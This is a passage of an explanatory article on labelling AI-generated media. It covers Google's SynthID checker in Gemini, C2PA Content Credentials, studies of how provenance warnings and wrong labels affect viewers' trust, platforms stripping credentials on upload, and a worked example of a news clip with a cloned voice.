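The time range that the app reports is approximate. According to Google's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the watermark may not be present throughout that range, so "10–20 seconds" could refer to a single cloned sentence lasting three seconds. A positive result means only that Google's AI made or edited all or part of the item. The app may also report that the result is unclear, for instance because an edit was too small to carry a detectable watermark, as erasing a number plate might be.

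Google is less careful about negative results. Its help page says that if the app finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the item, although another company's AI might have. But Google also says there that a watermark can become undetectable after many alterations, so a negative result can't rule out Google's own AI.

The Gemini app also cannot recognise SynthID watermarks from other companies, some of which have started using the method. If one of those companies' tools had cloned the woman's voice, Gemini would report no SynthID in either the sound or the picture, and the user might conclude that the voice was real.

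The app also reads Content Credentials, but only if they are stored in the file, so someone checking a repost with Gemini could not use the copy of the manifest that the news site keeps on its own server. The app accepts one file at a time, up to 100 MB, and videos must be shorter than 90 seconds. Users can check about ten videos in 24 hours, with a total length of five minutes. That allows seven clips as long as the flood clip, which is enough for a curious viewer but too few for a busy newsroom.

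Google also says Gemini uses "its own reasoning" when it answers. A reply could therefore combine a watermark result with the model's judgement of how the video looks. General-purpose models did poorly at that kind of judgement in the *MOZAIC* tests, so the app should present the watermark result separately from the model's judgement.

Some people have already misunderstood what the tool does. MediaPost's *Gemini Can Now Identify When Videos Are Generated By Google AI* told advertisers that the technology shows whether a video is "authentic or fake". The tool only looks for a mark from one company's AI.

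### How sure a checker should be

Young and colleagues recommend that public checkers consider displaying only high-confidence results. They worked through 60 combinations of results from signed metadata (C2PA manifests), watermarks and fingerprints (codes calculated from a file's content and used to look up similar files). Only 20 gave high confidence, and in those the file either carried a valid manifest that matched it exactly or had a watermark that led to a matching manifest in a database. The 60 combinations are not a sample of real files, so they don't show that a third of checks would succeed. Until more tools use C2PA, the researchers expect most files to have no usable record.

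Under this rule, a repost of the flood clip might carry no notice. Re-saving the file removes the manifest, and even if a surviving watermark leads to a stored copy of it, that copy no longer matches the file exactly. Young and colleagues would let forensic investigators see such a result but would be wary of showing it to the public.

The researchers' caution is right for the claim "This is exactly the file that the news site published." It seems excessive for "AI made or changed at least some of the sound", as long as the watermark detector rarely gives false alarms and the watermark is hard to forge. The researchers do accept that a public checker may show weaker results if it clearly separates them from strong ones. A platform could add, "This file has changed since the AI tool marked it."

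### Confusing a faulty record with a false message

People may stop believing a true message because its provenance record is faulty. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom rated nine posts in a Twitter-like feed, first without provenance information and then with it. About half of them saw some records marked "incomplete" or "invalid". "Incomplete" meant that somebody had edited the file without updating its record, and "invalid" meant that somebody had tampered with the record. The researchers didn't explain either word, to imitate how platforms usually introduce such notices.

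Compared with a normal record, an "incomplete" record lowered belief in one true news post by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and an "invalid" record lowered belief in another true news post by 1.16 points. Each warning appeared on only two posts, so the effects may be larger or smaller on other posts.

Some suspicion of a tampered record is reasonable, but an incomplete record often has an innocent cause. Participants' comments suggest that they confused the reliability of the record with that of the content. One participant liked a colour change because it indicated "there could be a problem with the image", although the colour referred to the record. Another wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". Yet participants rated their understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5 on average.

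C2PA's guidance for designers, written for version 2.2 of the standard, still suggests similar wording. In its example, a camera signs a photograph and someone then lightly edits it in software that doesn't support the standard. C2PA expects this to be common until more software does, and suggests the warning "These Content Credentials contain incomplete provenance". A label such as "Someone edited this photograph in software that doesn't keep a record" would explain the gap without suggesting that the photograph is unreliable.

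Newer work on displays includes the graded indicator in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. But Young and colleagues still list as a research question how to describe a mixture of authentic and synthetic content across modalities. A publisher can test wording such as "We found no AI mark in the picture" by showing it to people and asking, "Could AI have made the picture?" The right answer is "yes", and anyone who answers "no" has taken the sentence as proof of authenticity.

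### Wrong labels and automatic labelling

A wrong label would do less harm if viewers could tell it was wrong. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces for four seconds each while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. The faces were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label, and half of the labels were wrong.

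Brain responses to real and AI-generated faces didn't clearly differ, and the researchers concluded that viewers had no reliable way to reject an incorrect label. Wrongly labelled faces seemed to produce a slightly larger P3 than unlabelled faces. This response is associated with re-evaluating what one sees, so the increase might mean that some viewers noticed the mismatch. However, the estimated increase was 0.17 microvolts, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.36, so there may have been no increase.

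The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers chose AI faces that an earlier group found easy to recognise. On average, 84% of that group rated them above 70 on a scale where 100 meant "definitely AI", so the faces evidently did contain clues that they were AI-made. Participants in the main study also rated how likely it was that AI had helped make each face. Those ratings would have shown directly whether people followed the wrong labels, but the published results cover only brain activity and gaze.

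Other evidence suggests that platforms that label automatically can't rely on viewers to catch wrong labels. In the British news experiment by Adena and colleagues, people who saw no label or credit called a real photograph AI-generated about as often as they did an AI image.

Those mistakes can be common even with a good detector. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 clips have a cloned voice, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will label 45 cloned voices and about ten real ones, so roughly one label in six will be wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces this to about one in 50.

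The EEG researchers suggest that reporting how accurate a labelling system is may matter more than refining a label's wording. The most useful figure for viewers is the share of automatic labels that are wrong, because the false-alarm rate alone makes the labels sound more reliable than they are. The platform should also show whether a label comes from the publisher or a detector.

### Who knows what about each part

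Information about parts gets lost because nobody sees every stage of a partly synthetic message.

| Who | What they know | What they often don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The company whose AI made a part | What its system generated or changed | What the editor combined it with |
| The editor | Which recordings and AI outputs went into the message, and why | What will happen to the file after publication |
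| The platform | What was in the uploaded file and which marks survived | What happened before the upload |

The record of which parts AI made can first be lost when the editor combines them. Young and colleagues point out that somebody can copy AI-generated pixels into another picture without the new file recording where they came from.

More information is lost when files are uploaded. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post tested this by posting a video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms. The video had Content Credentials naming OpenAI. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube displayed any sign that the video was AI-generated.

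For an audit published in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of them, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Results also depended on whose AI had made the content. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But the tests measured only whether a label appeared, so a platform that put only "AI info" on the flood clip would pass.

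Marks can fail even when one company runs both the AI tools and the platform. According to EBU Spotlight, TikTok acknowledges that its checker may miss content from its own tools if the metadata is gone, the watermark has degraded, or the content was made before the marks were introduced.

Displays can also leave out details. According to C2PA's guidance for designers, earlier displays summarised only the latest manifest. If somebody cropped the flood clip and signed the result, the summary might mention the crop but not the cloned voice. C2PA now suggests summarising the important steps from the whole history.

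Only the editor can describe all the parts of a video, so a platform should ask the person uploading it about the voice and the picture separately. The platform can then compare the answers with any marks in the file. If the uploader says the voice is real but the audio contains an AI watermark, the platform should have someone investigate before publishing a label.

### The flood clip from phone to feed

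Suppose the woman's phone doesn't sign its recordings, so her footage has no mark. The company that clones her voice adds a watermark and signed metadata to the audio. The caption is too short for a reliable watermark, so the news site's publishing software tags it on the web page as written by a language model.

The editor knows where all three parts came from. She signs a manifest that lists the sound as AI-made and the footage as the woman's file. She publishes the clip with the label "Footage: local resident. Voice: AI. Caption: AI."

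Somebody then downloads the clip and posts it on a platform with the same caption but without the label. The platform removes the manifest when it re-saves the file, and the caption's tag is not copied from the news site's page, so only the watermark in the sound remains. The platform can detect this watermark and displays this notice: "AI made or changed at least some of the sound. We found no AI mark in the picture, but AI could still have made or changed it. The caption is too short for us to check."

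| Question | What the site's label tells a viewer | What the platform's notice tells a viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a recording of the woman's own voice? | No | Cannot tell, since AI may have changed only the background noise |
| Did a camera record the street? | Yes, if the viewer trusts the site | Cannot tell |
| Did a person write the caption? | No | Cannot tell |
| Did the river rise two metres? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

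The platform's notice is accurate, but a viewer who relied on it alone would have to answer "cannot tell" to all four questions. With the site's label, a viewer can answer the first three, because the editor who made the clip knew how she had made it.

The site could make its label easier to recover by adding its own watermark to the finished clip, with a code that links to the manifest on its server. C2PA describes this combination as a way to find a record after a file has lost it. A platform that supported it could show the site's description of the voice and footage next to the platform's own result, and warn that the file has changed since the site signed it. The manifest would still not cover the caption, so the site should include "Caption: AI" in the words it puts on the picture.
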